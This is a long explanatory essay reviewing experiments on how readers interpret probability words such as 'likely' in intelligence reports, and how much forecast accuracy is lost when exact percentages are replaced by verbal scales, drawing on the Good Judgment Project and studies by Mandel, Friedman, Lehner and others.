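If brackets help because they contain numbers, it is natural to ask whether the word is still needed. Mandel and Irwin tested this with 1,202 people from an online panel in the US and Canada. Participants first saw the NATO scale. They then read about 1,000 displaced civilians and an analyst's forecast that it was "likely", or "unlikely", that half of them would survive (or, in another version, die). One group saw only the word, another saw the word with its NATO range, and a third saw only the range. These are the results for the 902 participants who saw the scale with its numbers:

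| Measure | Word only | Word and range | Range only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the participant's range inside NATO's | 40% | 72% | 75% |
| Best estimates inside NATO's range | 40% | 69% | 69% |
| Average distance of the best estimate from the middle of NATO's range | 20.6 points | 14.1 points | 15.0 points |

Adding the range to the word helped on every measure, but adding the word to the range brought no statistically significant improvement on any of them. The numbers also had an advantage among people who had reopened the scale just before answering.

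Some participants in the word-only group saw a version of the scale that listed the five terms in order, without numbers. They did almost as well as those who saw the full scale. The share of their range that fell inside NATO's was 33%, compared with 40% for those who saw the full scale, and the two groups did not differ significantly on the two measures based on best estimates. So the numbers in a separate table made little difference to how people read the word.

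Surprisingly, the median best estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were almost the same in the word-only group, at about 50%. In that group, 37% answered between 49% and 51%, compared with 6% of those who saw only the range. Mandel and Irwin suggest that many of them meant "I don't know", and that roughly one person in ten may be unable to translate such words into numbers. But the forecast was that *half* of the civilians would survive, which may have prompted people to answer 50% when they had no other number to go on. Without any context, Wintle's participants took "likely" to mean 75% on average and "unlikely" to mean 22%. The 50% medians are therefore weak evidence that most readers cannot distinguish the two words.

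The experiment also shows that words are not the only source of error. Among participants who saw only a range, 31% gave a best estimate outside it, although the range was in the sentence they were given. About 19% of all participants gave a best estimate below their own lowest figure or above their own highest, so some people were evidently careless or confused by the task.

According to Mandel and Irwin, only one earlier study had compared numbers with and without words, and it concerned the risks of a cancer treatment. People overestimated the risks much more when they read a word such as "common" followed by "up to 1 in 10" than when they saw only the number. This may be because "common" suggests a chance well above 10%.

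### Building a scale from ordinary usage

Readers might follow a scale more closely if it matched the way they already use the words. Ho and colleagues tried to build such a scale from the US answers in Budescu's international survey, in which 331 to 352 people gave a lowest, highest and best estimate for each of four IPCC terms, shown outside any sentence. Ho and colleagues used two methods to set the boundaries between terms.

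The simpler method uses only the best estimates. For each term, the researchers plot how many people chose each percentage. The curves for "very unlikely" and "unlikely" cross at 15%, which becomes the boundary because more people chose the percentages below it for "very unlikely" than for "unlikely", and the reverse is true above it.

The other method uses the membership functions described earlier. Researchers need only three answers per person to draw the function as a triangle. If someone says that "likely" means at least 50%, at most 90% and ideally 70%, the word's fit rises from zero at 50% to its maximum at 70%, then falls to zero at 90%. The researchers average everyone's functions for each word and set the boundary between adjacent words where one starts to fit better than the other.

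| Term | IPCC | From best estimates | From membership functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 65–100% | 75–100% |
| Likely | over 66% | 45–65% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 15–45% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 0–15% | 0–15% |

Ho and colleagues tested the new scales on the survey's British and Australian participants, whose answers they had not used to set the boundaries. The British participants' best estimates fell within the IPCC's ranges 27% of the time and within the membership-function ranges 50% of the time. For the Australians, the figures were 25% and 45%.

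They repeated the exercise with intelligence analysts. They asked 34 Canadian analysts to rate how well 11 probabilities, from 0% to 100%, fitted each of eight phrases, then built a scale from the ratings and tested it on 27 British analysts. The British analysts' readings fell within the new ranges 79% of the time, against 53% for the US scale and 56% for the UK scale then in use. For most phrases, their readings were closer to the US scale than to the UK one.

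A scale based on how one group uses the words predicts how another group uses them better than a committee's scale does. But part of the improvement is automatic, because wider bands include more answers. The IPCC's "very likely" covers 10 percentage points, while the usage-based version covers 25.

The new ranges also let a forecaster call an event "likely" when she thinks it probably won't happen, because "likely" starts at 40%. People in the IPCC surveys tended to give answers close to 50%, and a scale that fits their answers builds this tendency into the official definitions. Wintle and colleagues built scales in the same way from the context-free answers of 809 people, and these came reasonably close to the existing US scale. Ho and colleagues accept that no scale will suit everyone. The boundaries depend on the audience, the subject and the number of terms, so each institution would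 need to run its own survey.

### The case for replacing words with numbers

Dhami and Mandel go further and conclude from this research that agencies should give numbers, as exact or as loose as the evidence allows. Mandel and Irwin think their own results support this, and they also object to putting a scale's ranges in brackets after its words. The range in "likely (55–80%)" defines the word rather than showing how unsure the analyst is about the event. If she thinks the chance is between 75% and 80%, a reader might wrongly conclude that she can't narrow it down further than 55–80%. Without the word, she could write "75–80%". Ho and colleagues suggest a compromise in which analysts keep the word but can add a narrower range when they have grounds for one.

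Probability words can also carry implicit advice, even though ODNI forbids analysts to shape their judgments in favour of a policy. The interests of writers and readers conflict too. Mandel and Irwin cite several studies in which people preferred to state probabilities in words but to receive them as numbers.

Institutions usually object that numbers suggest false precision. Between 2004 and 2011, analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit nevertheless added numbers out of ten to their words, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Wintle and colleagues report that staff resisted at first, especially over percentages, because readers might take them for scientific calculations. The staff later got used to the numbers, which also made them pay more attention to their judgments. This account covers only one unit and comes from Alan Barnes, who promoted the change, but it shows that an intelligence organisation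 can work this way for years.

Others object to the scales themselves. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a US national security publication, calls the US scale "restrictive and cumbersome", claims that analysts seldom use it, and argues that much of the best analysis takes place in quick emails and phone calls. The author recalls debates over whether an event was "likely" or "very likely", and writes that the customer only needed to know it was "likely, and more than probable". But "likely" and "probable" mean the same thing on the US scale, so the phrase illustrates why ODNI wanted a scale.

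Official scales are also harder to use for people with weaker mathematical skills, the group that some institutions worry will not understand numerical probabilities. In both Wintle's experiment and Mandel and Irwin's, these people followed the official scale less closely. Mandel and Irwin concede that words are easier to produce than numbers. Where ease matters most, they think a scale may be better than nothing, because it can steer writers away from the vaguest expressions. They doubt that a scale will do this if it includes "realistic possibility", as the UK's does.

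### Probability and confidence in the evidence

Besides the probability of an event, intelligence reports often express analytic confidence, which is how far an analyst trusts the basis for a judgment, including the quality of the sources and the reasoning. Someone who has examined a coin can say with high confidence that it has a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone asked about a boxing match between two boxers they know nothing about might also say 50%, but with low confidence, since a single fact about either boxer could change the estimate.

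Readers easily confuse confidence with probability, because "we have high confidence that the regime will fall" sounds like a high probability. ODNI therefore bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. The National Intelligence University, part of the US intelligence community, reviewed the practice using information up to April 2019, in a paper ODNI released in 2024. It found that the rule had not ended the confusion. Agencies used different criteria for "high", "moderate" and "low" confidence, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default.

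Probability and confidence are not independent, which is part of the difficulty. The paper gives the example of an analyst who says a country will "almost certainly" invade its neighbour tomorrow, then states low confidence in that judgment. This makes no sense, because an analyst needs good evidence to be almost certain. The paper also notes that critics accuse confidence levels of false precision even though they are expressed in words, so the complaint is not limited to numbers.

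In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, experimented with a system that separated probability from confidence more clearly. It used percentages for the probability of a judgment and letters for confidence in the sources, but the agency later dropped it. An analyst could also convey much of the difference with a numerical range, such as "between 30% and 70%" for the boxing match, but would still need to explain what was wrong with the evidence.

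### What agencies have done since

The agencies have kept their standard terms. The Director of National Intelligence approved the US standards again in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*, and ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still listed the directive in July 2026. The National Intelligence University's paper had set out four options for confidence levels: better guidance, a more rigorous definition, a replacement, or no change. The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage*, another opinion piece, calls for ODNI to modernise its standards, but mainly because analysts now compete with commercial services and AI-generated analysis.

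In the UK, PHIA's current guidance, published on 24 March 2025, pairs the Probability Yardstick with a separate framework for rating analytic confidence. In standards published the same day, PHIA tells analysts to use the yardstick and to explain any other probability wording. PHIA also says it drew on academic research for the yardstick's terms and ranges, and matched them as closely as possible to how an average reader understands them. Defence Intelligence has published an infographic of the yardstick to explain the wording of its public updates on the war in Ukraine.

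British assessments can include the yardstick, so readers may not need to follow a link. That should help somewhat, but readers still have to look away from the sentence to find the range. In the experiments, people's interpretations were much closer to the official meaning when the numbers were in the sentence.

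## Does putting a number on a forecast make it more accurate?

Numbers help readers understand what a forecaster meant, but they may not make the forecast more accurate. Mark Lowenthal, a scholar with three decades of experience in US intelligence, argued in a textbook that an analyst who says 70% instead of 60% expresses only "greater conviction", because both figures rest on gut feeling. If he is right, analysts lose nothing by writing "likely" for both. Friedman and colleagues quote this objection and test it on 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project.

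### Turning numbers into words

The forecasts came from 1,832 volunteers, who answered 380 yes-or-no questions between 2011 and 2015. One question was whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Everyone answered in percentages and could revise their answers until the question closed. The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and gave a random subset an hour of training in forecasting. Each year it named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters".

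To imitate the use of words, Friedman and colleagues coarsened the forecasts, which means replacing exact probabilities with the midpoint of a wider band. They did this in three steps:

1. They calculated the Brier score of the original numbers.
2. They divided the scale from 0% to 100% into bands, one for each expression, and moved every forecast to the midpoint of its band. If a forecast fell on a boundary, they chose the band at random.
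3. They calculated the Brier score again and expressed the change as a percentage of the original score. If a group's score on a question rose from 0.160 to 0.200, coarsening had made it 25% worse.

Forecasts on the same question are not independent, so the researchers averaged each group's scores on each question before testing for statistical significance. This cut the sample from 888,328 forecasts to 380 questions.

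The researchers imitated four ways of expressing uncertainty. Phrases such as "we judge" suggest only that a claim is probably true, so they divide the probability scale into two bands, with midpoints of 25% and 75%. The terms "low", "moderate" and "high confidence" divide it into three bands. The other two were official US scales with seven terms each, an older one with equal bands and one from 2015 with unequal bands.

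Treating confidence levels as probabilities is questionable, because they describe the evidence, not the chance of the event. Friedman and colleagues reply that analysts often confuse the two. A 2017 US assessment of Russian interference in the presidential election included the seven-step scale, but its key judgments gave confidence levels instead of using the scale's terms. Still, the three equal bands are an assumption, so the results for confidence levels are rougher than those for the official scales.

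### What happens to 57% and 79%

On the 2015 US scale, "likely" means 55–80%, with a midpoint of 67.5%. Coarsening therefore turns forecasts of 57% and 79% into the same number. To see what this costs, suppose that both forecasts were exactly right, so that the events really had chances of 57% and 79%. If an event has a true chance p and the forecaster states q, then:

Expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

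The first part comes from the uncertainty of the event, and even a perfect forecaster can't avoid it. The second part is the penalty for stating the wrong probability.

| True chance | Expected score if stated exactly | Expected score if stated as 67.5% | Penalty | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 0.2451 | 0.2561 | 0.0110 | 4.5% |
| 79% | 0.1659 | 0.1791 | 0.0132 | 8.0% |

These are close to the worst cases, because both forecasts are near the edge of the band. A forecast of 68% would lose almost no accuracy.

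Coarsening can also improve a forecast. Suppose the events to which a forecaster gives a 79% chance happen only 65% of the time. Her penalty is (0.65 − 0.79)² = 0.0196. If she had written "likely" and a reader had taken this to mean 67.5%, the penalty would have been 0.0006. Overconfidence is common, so the tournament forecasts could well have become more accurate when the researchers coarsened them.

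### How much accuracy the words cost

On the whole, the forecasts became less accurate. The table gives the average increase in the Brier score, with the median in brackets:

| Group | Average original Brier score | US scale (2015) | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 0.7% (0.9%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
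| Trained teams | 0.136 | 0.8% (0.9%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% (1.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

The 2015 US scale made most forecasters only slightly less accurate. It raised a score of 0.153 by 0.7%, or about 0.001. But the loss was consistent across questions. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2015), an earlier version of the study, found that the scale made scores worse on 72% of its 288 questions. Vaguer language reduced accuracy far more. An analyst who writes "we judge" where the scale offers "likely" loses much more information than one who writes "likely" and leaves out the 70%.

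Better forecasters lost more accuracy when their forecasts were rounded, because their numbers contained more information. But the average percentage losses for superforecasters exaggerate the difference. Suppose a superforecaster gives an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen. Her Brier score is 0.0004. If forecasts are rounded into only two bands, hers becomes 25% and her score becomes 0.0625. That is an increase of only about 0.06, but the new score is more than 150 times the old one. A few questions like this can dominate an average of percentages, so the medians are a better guide.

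The 2015 scale reduced accuracy less on average than the seven equal bands because it has narrow bands near 0% and 100%, with wider bands elsewhere. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* found that coarsening forecasts in the scale's "likely" band reduced accuracy by an average of 2.5% for all forecasters and 5.6% for superforecasters. In the "very unlikely" band (5–20%), coarsening made the forecasts more accurate, even those of the superforecasters.

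Readers may not take every word to mean the midpoint of its band. Someone who knows that analysts mostly use "almost certain" for chances of 98% or 99% will read it that way. The researchers therefore also replaced forecasts with the average forecast in each band, which reduced the losses for most groups but did not remove them.

### Rare events

The US scale uses "almost no chance" for anything from 1% to 5%, with a midpoint of 3%. For an insurer covering a $1 billion satellite, a 1% chance of losing it means an expected loss of $10 million, and a 5% chance means $50 million. But replacing either number with 3% adds only (0.02)² = 0.0004 to the expected Brier score, about a thirtieth of the penalty in the "likely" example.

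This is because the Brier score depends on the distance in percentage points. Saying 3% when the chance is 1% overstates the risk threefold, but on average it worsens the score no more than saying 52% when the chance is 50%. A logarithmic score is more sensitive to such ratios. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, with the sign reversed so that lower is better, as with the Brier score.

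| True chance | Stated chance | Expected Brier penalty | Expected logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 0.0004 | 0.0008 |
| 1% | 3% | 0.0004 | 0.0092 |
| 5% | 3% | 0.0004 | 0.0057 |

Friedman and colleagues partly correct for this by reporting percentage changes. An exact forecast of 1% has an expected Brier score of only 0.0099, so a penalty of 0.0004 makes the score 4% worse.

The logarithmic score also penalizes underestimating a risk more than overestimating it. Saying 1% when the chance is 5% adds 0.041 to the expected penalty, while saying 5% when it is 1% adds 0.025. If someone says 0% and the event happens, the penalty is infinite. To use this score, the researchers had to change forecasts of 0% and 100%, which made up 19% of the data, to 1% and 99%.

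The researchers divided the probability scale into seven equal bands and looked separately at forecasts in the lowest and highest bands (0–14% and 86–100%). Replacing the exact numbers with bands made superforecasters' median Brier score 32% worse and their median logarithmic score 55% worse. For all forecasters together, it *improved* the median Brier score by 0.5% and the median logarithmic score by 7.5%. So if a superforecaster gives a forecast of 2%, the exact number is worth keeping. Ordinary forecasters' extreme forecasts tended to be too close to 0% or 100%, and a vaguer statement would often have scored better.

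### Longer horizons

On average, people made their forecasts 76 days before the question closed, but many forecasts were much easier than this average suggests, such as giving an event a 1% chance with a week to go. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* separates these easy forecasts and compares the rest. With only two bands, the median loss of accuracy for all forecasters was 42% for forecasts made up to 29 days ahead and 11.5% for those made at least 83 days ahead. Superforecasters' median loss on the 2015 US scale fell from 5.8% to 1.3%.

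The losses remained statistically significant in these long-term comparisons, so they don't depend on easy questions. But they get smaller as forecasts look further ahead, and three months is still short-term for most strategic planning. These results don't show that it is useful to distinguish 60% from 70% for an event ten years away. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) analysed judgments made in 1988 and 1997 over periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders, so the precision a long-range forecast can support probably also varies with the subject.

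### Do people judge better in numbers?

Everyone in the tournament gave numbers, so the study compares those numbers with less precise versions of them. It does not show what the forecasters would have said if they had been thinking in words. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that they had no randomised comparison, but argue that analysts must place a judgment on the number line before they can choose a term from an official scale. That may be how analysts should use a scale, but many probably just pick the word that sounds right.

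Words might even produce better judgments than numbers. In the 1980s Zimmer argued that giving a number should take more effort and leave more room for bias, because people discussed uncertainty in words long before mathematicians developed probability theory in the seventeenth century. In one of his experiments, reviewed in *Processing Linguistic Probabilities* (Budescu and Wallsten, 1995), 90 soldiers answered 150 political science questions and stated their confidence in words. They seemed better calibrated than people usually are with numbers, but Zimmer had no suitable comparison group answering in numbers.

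Wallsten, Budescu and Zwick (1993) directly compared numbers with words in *Comparing the Calibration and Coherence of Numerical and Verbal Probability Judgments*. As Budescu and Wallsten describe it, 21 people judged 600 statements about geography, demography and history. Half were true, and the other half were their false counterparts. A pair might be "Norway has more people than Denmark" and "Denmark has more people than Norway". Participants gave their confidence in numbers in one session and in words in another. They chose their own words, and the researchers used membership functions to measure what each phrase meant to each person.

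Accuracy scores were virtually the same whether people expressed probabilities in words or numbers. Their judgments were also equally coherent, meaning that the probabilities they gave to a statement and its opposite added up to about 100% either way. But people were more overconfident when they used words, and they answered "50%" more often than they answered "toss-up", its verbal equivalent.

Budescu and Wallsten suggest that these differences are related. Someone with only a vague opinion may say 50% when asked for a number, because no outcome can prove it wrong. The same person may choose "fairly likely" when asked for words. The researchers left out the middle category when they measured overconfidence, so many vague opinions would have dropped out of the numerical results but stayed in the verbal ones. Asking for numbers may therefore have hidden some overconfidence without reducing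 it.

Other comparisons also found little difference. In one, participants watched someone draw balls from one of two urns with known contents, and judged which urn it was. Their verbal judgments varied more than their numerical ones but were closer to the correct probability on average, at least when the researchers used the best-fitting number for each phrase. Numbers did better in a study of physicians, but Budescu and Wallsten question whether its "correct" answers referred to the same events as the physicians' estimates. They conclude that neither form is systematically more accurate.

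I don't think this proves that words and numbers are equally accurate. An experiment with 21 people could easily miss a difference as small as the 0.7% loss from the US scale, and judging facts or urns isn't the same as forecasting a war. The experiments also gave words an unusual advantage, because the researchers knew what each phrase meant to each participant. In the urn experiment, they knew this for 14 to 16 phrases per person, about twice as many as the US scale has. Someone reading an intelligence report doesn't know what its writer means by each phrase. People seem able to express their judgments about equally well in words or numbers, and accuracy seems to suffer mainly when they have to choose from a few official terms or when readers have to guess what they meant.

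Numbers could still help forecasters over time. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* gives the example of an analyst who thinks that an aid programme has a 30% chance of success and then receives slightly encouraging news. She can move to 32%, but the news is too minor to change the word she would use. After ten such reports, a forecaster using words may have lost track of how much the evidence has changed overall. This is plausible, and forecasters who revised more often did tend to make finer distinctions. But forecasters in the project chose how often to revise, so those who revised more may just have been more diligent.

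### Arithmetic with probability words

Numbers have a clearer advantage when people need to combine forecasts. Suppose an invasion requires four steps, and each has a 75% chance if the previous ones succeed. The chance of all four is 0.75⁴, or about 32%. If a report calls each step "likely", readers may conclude that the invasion is likely too. Even if they look up the US range for "likely", 55–80%, they can only calculate that the chance of invasion is between 9% and 41%.

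Mandel, Dhami and colleagues (2021), in *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, ran four experiments in which 783 participants, including some intelligence analysts, averaged and multiplied sets of four probabilities. Those given exact numbers answered more accurately and coherently than those given words, even when the researchers controlled for calculator use. They did better partly because they were more likely to work out the answer instead of guessing.

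In the fourth experiment, participants who received ranges, such as 70–80%, did no better than those who received words. This counts against the recommendation that forecasters use ranges when they are unsure. Forecasters could avoid the problem by giving a best estimate as well as the range.

These experiments show that people make fewer mistakes when they use probabilities stated in numbers, but not that the original probabilities are better when stated that way. Fewer mistakes in use matter because many forecasts depend on other forecasts. The Good Judgment Project won its tournament by pooling many people's probabilities, giving more weight to those with better records, and then moving the result closer to 0% or 100%. If the forecasts had been in words, the project would have had to translate them into numbers first.

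### False precision

In 2007 the US National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole intelligence community, said that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". This is partly a worry about how readers will react, which rounding tests can't address because they only show whether the extra detail contains any information.

Dividing the probability scale into seven equal bands puts 60% and 70% in the same band, from 57% to 71%. Moving every forecast in that band to its midpoint worsened Brier scores by an average of 2.3% for all forecasters and 7.0% for superforecasters. Distinctions of this size were therefore more than expressions of conviction, which answers Lowenthal fairly directly.

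But each further step in precision is worth less. Imagine a perfectly calibrated forecaster who uses every part of the scale equally often. Her expected Brier score is 1/6, or about 0.167. If we round her forecasts to the midpoints of B equal bands, the average penalty is 1/(12B²), which makes her score worse by a fraction of 1/(2B²):

| Number of equal bands | Increase in the Brier score |
|---|---|
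| 2 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 5.6% |
| 7 | 1.0% |
| 11 | 0.4% |
| 20 | 0.1% |

Most of the accuracy gained by putting a number on a forecast comes from using more than two or three categories. Even an ideal forecaster gains very little by saying 63% rather than 65%. Small differences matter more near 0% and 100%, where superforecasters made many of their forecasts.

Friedman and colleagues also estimated how fine a scale each forecaster could use. They rounded each person's forecasts into equal-width bands, adding bands until the rounding no longer caused a statistically significant loss of accuracy. Superforecasters needed 11.3 bands on average, each about 9 percentage points wide. The average across the 1,714 forecasters in *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* was 3.8 bands.

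Ordinary forecasters may still be able to distinguish more than four levels of probability. The test needs many forecasts to detect a small loss of accuracy, so it gives a low number to anyone who answered few questions. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *precision of sets of forecasts*, adds that rounding can make scores jump up and down in small datasets and that the result depends on the scoring rule. One participant also doubts that a forecaster has a single level of precision. If events that someone gives 25% happen more often than those they give 5%, then the events they give 15% must happen at a different rate from at least one of these groups, even if there isn't enough data to show it.

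Once Friedman and colleagues accounted for accuracy, they found no significant relationship between forecasters' ability to make finer distinctions and their numeracy, education or thinking style. People who had received the hour of training could use about 0.7 more bands than those who had not, and working in a team added about 0.4.

Writing 37% instead of 40% does not by itself make someone a more precise forecaster. About half of the forecasts in the tournament were multiples of 10%, and another quarter were other multiples of 5%. People who avoided multiples of 10% more often were not significantly better at making fine distinctions, once the researchers controlled for their accuracy, effort and training.

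## How accurate are intelligence forecasts written in words?

The Good Judgment Project could score its volunteers because it asked them for percentage probabilities for precisely defined events. Intelligence agencies mostly state their forecasts in words, and most don't track their accuracy, according to Mandel and Irwin (2021) in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*. Reluctance is part of the reason, since many people in the US intelligence community would rather judge analysis by critical review, according to Lehner, Michelson and Adelman in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*.

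Two groups of researchers have scored intelligence forecasts written in words. In the US, researchers asked readers to assign probabilities to the forecasts in finished reports, and the accuracy ranged from fair to poor. In Canada, researchers used probabilities that the analysts themselves had already recorded for their forecasts, and the accuracy looked excellent.

### The inferred probability method

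Lehner and colleagues developed the American method, which has four steps:

1. Researchers list every event that a report forecasts, keeping close to its wording. They leave out conditional forecasts, such as "if sanctions tighten, the government will fall".
2. Several readers study the report and write down the probability they think it gives each event, whatever they believe themselves. If the report sets no time limit, the researchers supply one. They average the readers' answers.
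3. Other people, the raters, research whether each event happened. They work separately and see neither the report nor the readers' numbers, so they don't know what the authors expected.
4. The researchers score the averaged probabilities like any other numerical forecasts.

Three events from a 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq, a joint assessment by US agencies, show how this works in practice:

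| Event, January 2007 to mid-2009 | Readers' probabilities | Raters' verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Syria will provide a safe haven for expatriate Iraqi Baathists | 90%, 95%, 70% | Yes, yes |
| Outside actors will not be a major driver of violence in Iraq | 80%, 85%, no answer | No, don't know |
| Turkey will eliminate a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq | 70%, 30%, 50% | Yes, no |

The forecast about Syria was easy to score. The one about outside actors counted as a bad miss based on a single rater's judgment, although nobody had defined "major driver". The researchers dropped the one about Turkey because the raters disagreed. The original text said only that Turkey was "determined" to eliminate the safe haven, which describes an intention, so readers unsurprisingly gave very different numbers.

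### The test on fourteen documents

Lehner and colleagues applied the method to nine Stratfor forecasts, three documents from the defence publisher Jane's and two National Intelligence Estimates. These contained 237 forecast events. The raters' answers showed whether 187 of the events had happened, and 115 had. The 50 unresolved events were excluded.

The readers agreed fairly well. The answers of the three who read everything had a correlation of 0.70, where the maximum is 1. But one reader's probabilities averaged 71% and another's 62%, so some readers consistently took the same text to be more confident. All the readers worked for one research organisation, MITRE, and had professional experience in intelligence, policy or law. A more varied group might well have agreed less.

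The reports were reasonably well calibrated. The frequency of events differed from the probability readers assigned by an average of 11 percentage points. Of the 51 events to which readers gave about 90%, 41 happened. The reports were much weaker at distinguishing events that happened from those that did not, with average probabilities of 74% and 52% respectively.

Lehner and colleagues attribute the weak discrimination to what report authors choose to write about. Authors leave out obvious forecasts to save space, and they prefer to describe what will probably happen, so 61% of the probabilities fell between 70% and 90%. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster judged 100 events but published only the ten she thought about 75% likely, her published forecasts would show no discrimination, however much she knew. This is a good reason not to compare the authors' skill with that of tournament forecasters.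 The weak discrimination still matters to readers such as ministers, who can use only the forecasts that authors choose to publish.

For eleven of the documents, readers gave their numbers years after the events and may have remembered what happened. The researchers checked whether this mattered by using Stratfor's 2011 forecasts, for which readers gave their numbers in March of that year. Calibration was about the same, with an average gap of 13 points, against 15 for similar earlier Stratfor forecasts. This is mildly reassuring, though the documents covered different years and may have differed in difficulty.

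The raters may also have made mistakes. When two raters gave a verdict, they agreed 79% of the time, which implies that each was right about 88% of the time if their mistakes were independent. Random mistakes pull every observed frequency towards 50%, so they usually make calibration look worse than it is. Correcting for them raised the frequency in the 90% group from 80% to 84%. But two raters could easily misjudge a vague event in the same way, and the correction can't account for that.

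### Reports against a prediction market

*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) used imputed probabilities to compare the accuracy of intelligence reports with that of a prediction market, where people buy and sell shares in an event and the price serves as its probability. The US intelligence community ran the market on a classified network, with several hundred regular participants who traded using points instead of money.

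The researchers took 99 forecasts from 41 reports published between October 2012 and May 2014. Analysts from several agencies had agreed on each report. This time the researchers rewrote 71 of the forecasts so that their outcomes could be clearly judged. In a fictional example, a forecast that a country will be "more at risk of widespread internal violence" becomes a question about whether fighting between two named groups will kill at least 100 people within a week before 1 January 2014. The researchers left the other 28 forecasts "fuzzy", in language closer to the report's. The market's administrators posted all the questions and decided the outcomes.

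Five experienced analysts read the reports and imputed probabilities. Most questions had only two or three readers, and 16 had just one. The researchers compared these numbers with the market's on the day each reader answered. The absolute error is the average distance between the probability and the outcome:

| | Reports | Market |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error, all 99 questions | 0.416 | 0.302 |
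| Absolute error, 71 precise questions | 0.412 | 0.305 |
| Absolute error, 28 fuzzy questions | 0.427 | 0.300 |
| Calibration error | 0.097 | 0.047 |

The market was clearly more accurate than the reports, but neither did well. Both made events seem too probable. Readers took the reports to imply a 60–80% chance for 24 events, of which only eight happened, and a 20–40% chance for 29 events, of which one happened.

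Only 18 of the 99 events happened. Applying the Brier decomposition to Stastny and Lehner's grouped results gives a score of about 0.22 for the reports and 0.14 for the market. Someone who said 18% every time would have scored 0.15. This is a harsh comparison, because nobody knew the base rate in advance, but it means the market's advantage over the reports came largely from giving lower probabilities.

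Rewriting the events may have made the reports look worse. An author who correctly warns of unrest can seem wrong if the warning is judged by whether 100 people die in a week. However, the reports did no better on the fuzzy questions, so this is unlikely to be the main explanation.

The market also had newer information, because the questions were posted between 13 and 237 days after publication. That does not seem to be the main reason for its advantage, because the advantage should then have grown with the delay. Instead, it shrank from 0.170 for delays of up to 35 days to 0.017 for delays of more than 50 days. When the readers gave a second set of imputed probabilities that accounted for recent events, the error fell only slightly, from 0.416 to 0.394.

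### Whose forecasts were they?

Each reader had to give a personal forecast on a question before reading the report on it. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, doubts that readers could then set their own forecasts aside. He compares them to judges, who have trouble ignoring inadmissible evidence even when they know they should. The reports left plenty of room for personal views to influence how they were read, since the imputed probabilities differed by 50 points or more on 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers.

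Mandel found a correlation of 0.52 between the readers' personal forecasts and the probabilities they imputed to the reports. He also calculated Brier scores, counting each reader's answer separately:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Imputed to the report | 0.252 |
| Imputed to the report, allowing for recent events | 0.238 |
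| Readers' own, after reading the report | 0.150 |

When the readers forecast the events themselves, each working alone, they were about as accurate as the market. Mandel concludes that the study really compared the market with five analysts outside it, who did worse when guessing what a report meant than when forecasting an event.

Lehner and Stastny (2019) reply in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)* that two sets of forecasts of the same events will be correlated even without bias. If you predict next year's monthly temperatures in Toronto and then copy a weather website's predictions, the two sets will match closely because both are higher in summer. A fairer test is whether a reader's imputed probabilities match her own opinions better than they match another reader's. The average correlation was 0.43 with the reader's own opinions and 0.26 with another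 reader's. Lehner and Stastny estimate from this that personal views account for roughly 12% of the variation in the imputed probabilities.

This reply largely answers the claim that readers just repeated their own opinions. Mandel also reports a correlation of 0.98 between each reader's average score on personal forecasts and on imputed ones. But it comes from only five people, who answered different sets of questions, and anyone who happened to get hard questions would have scored badly on both. The readers' own forecasts were also more accurate than the imputed ones, so relying on them should have improved the reports' scores. Mandel answers that the effort to suppress a personal view adds random error. That is possible, but the study could not measure it.

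Lehner and Stastny also deny that a report contains a "correct" probability for readers to recover. Analysts who wrote "fair chance" may have had no number in mind, and the study measured the reports as readers understood them. This is a sensible way to judge a publication, but not the analysts who wrote it, because some of the error comes from how readers interpreted the words.

The evidence therefore still supports the narrower finding that the market gave more accurate probabilities than these five people got from the reports. Stastny and Lehner favour the explanation that pooling many people's forecasts beats expert consensus, but this has much weaker support. Five individuals' own forecasts matched the market without any pooling. Market participants also chose their own questions and received regular feedback on their accuracy, while analysts writing reports usually have their topics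 assigned. Mandel suggests a cleaner experiment, in which analysts using the official US terms, analysts using numbers and the market would all answer the same questions.

The reports may still have been useful. In 37 cases a reader moved away from the forecast the report implied, and in 32 of these the reader's own forecast improved. Stastny and Lehner take this to mean that readers learned from the analysis of causes even when they rejected the conclusion. But most of the events never happened, so some readers may have improved just by lowering their probabilities.

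### Canadian analysts who recorded numbers

The Canadian unit mentioned earlier, the Middle East and Africa division of the government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, allows a different kind of test. Its analysts put a number beside the words in their internal drafts, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". They chose from nine values ranging from 0/10 to 10/10, and their managers reviewed the choice. The numbers were removed before the reports went to clients.

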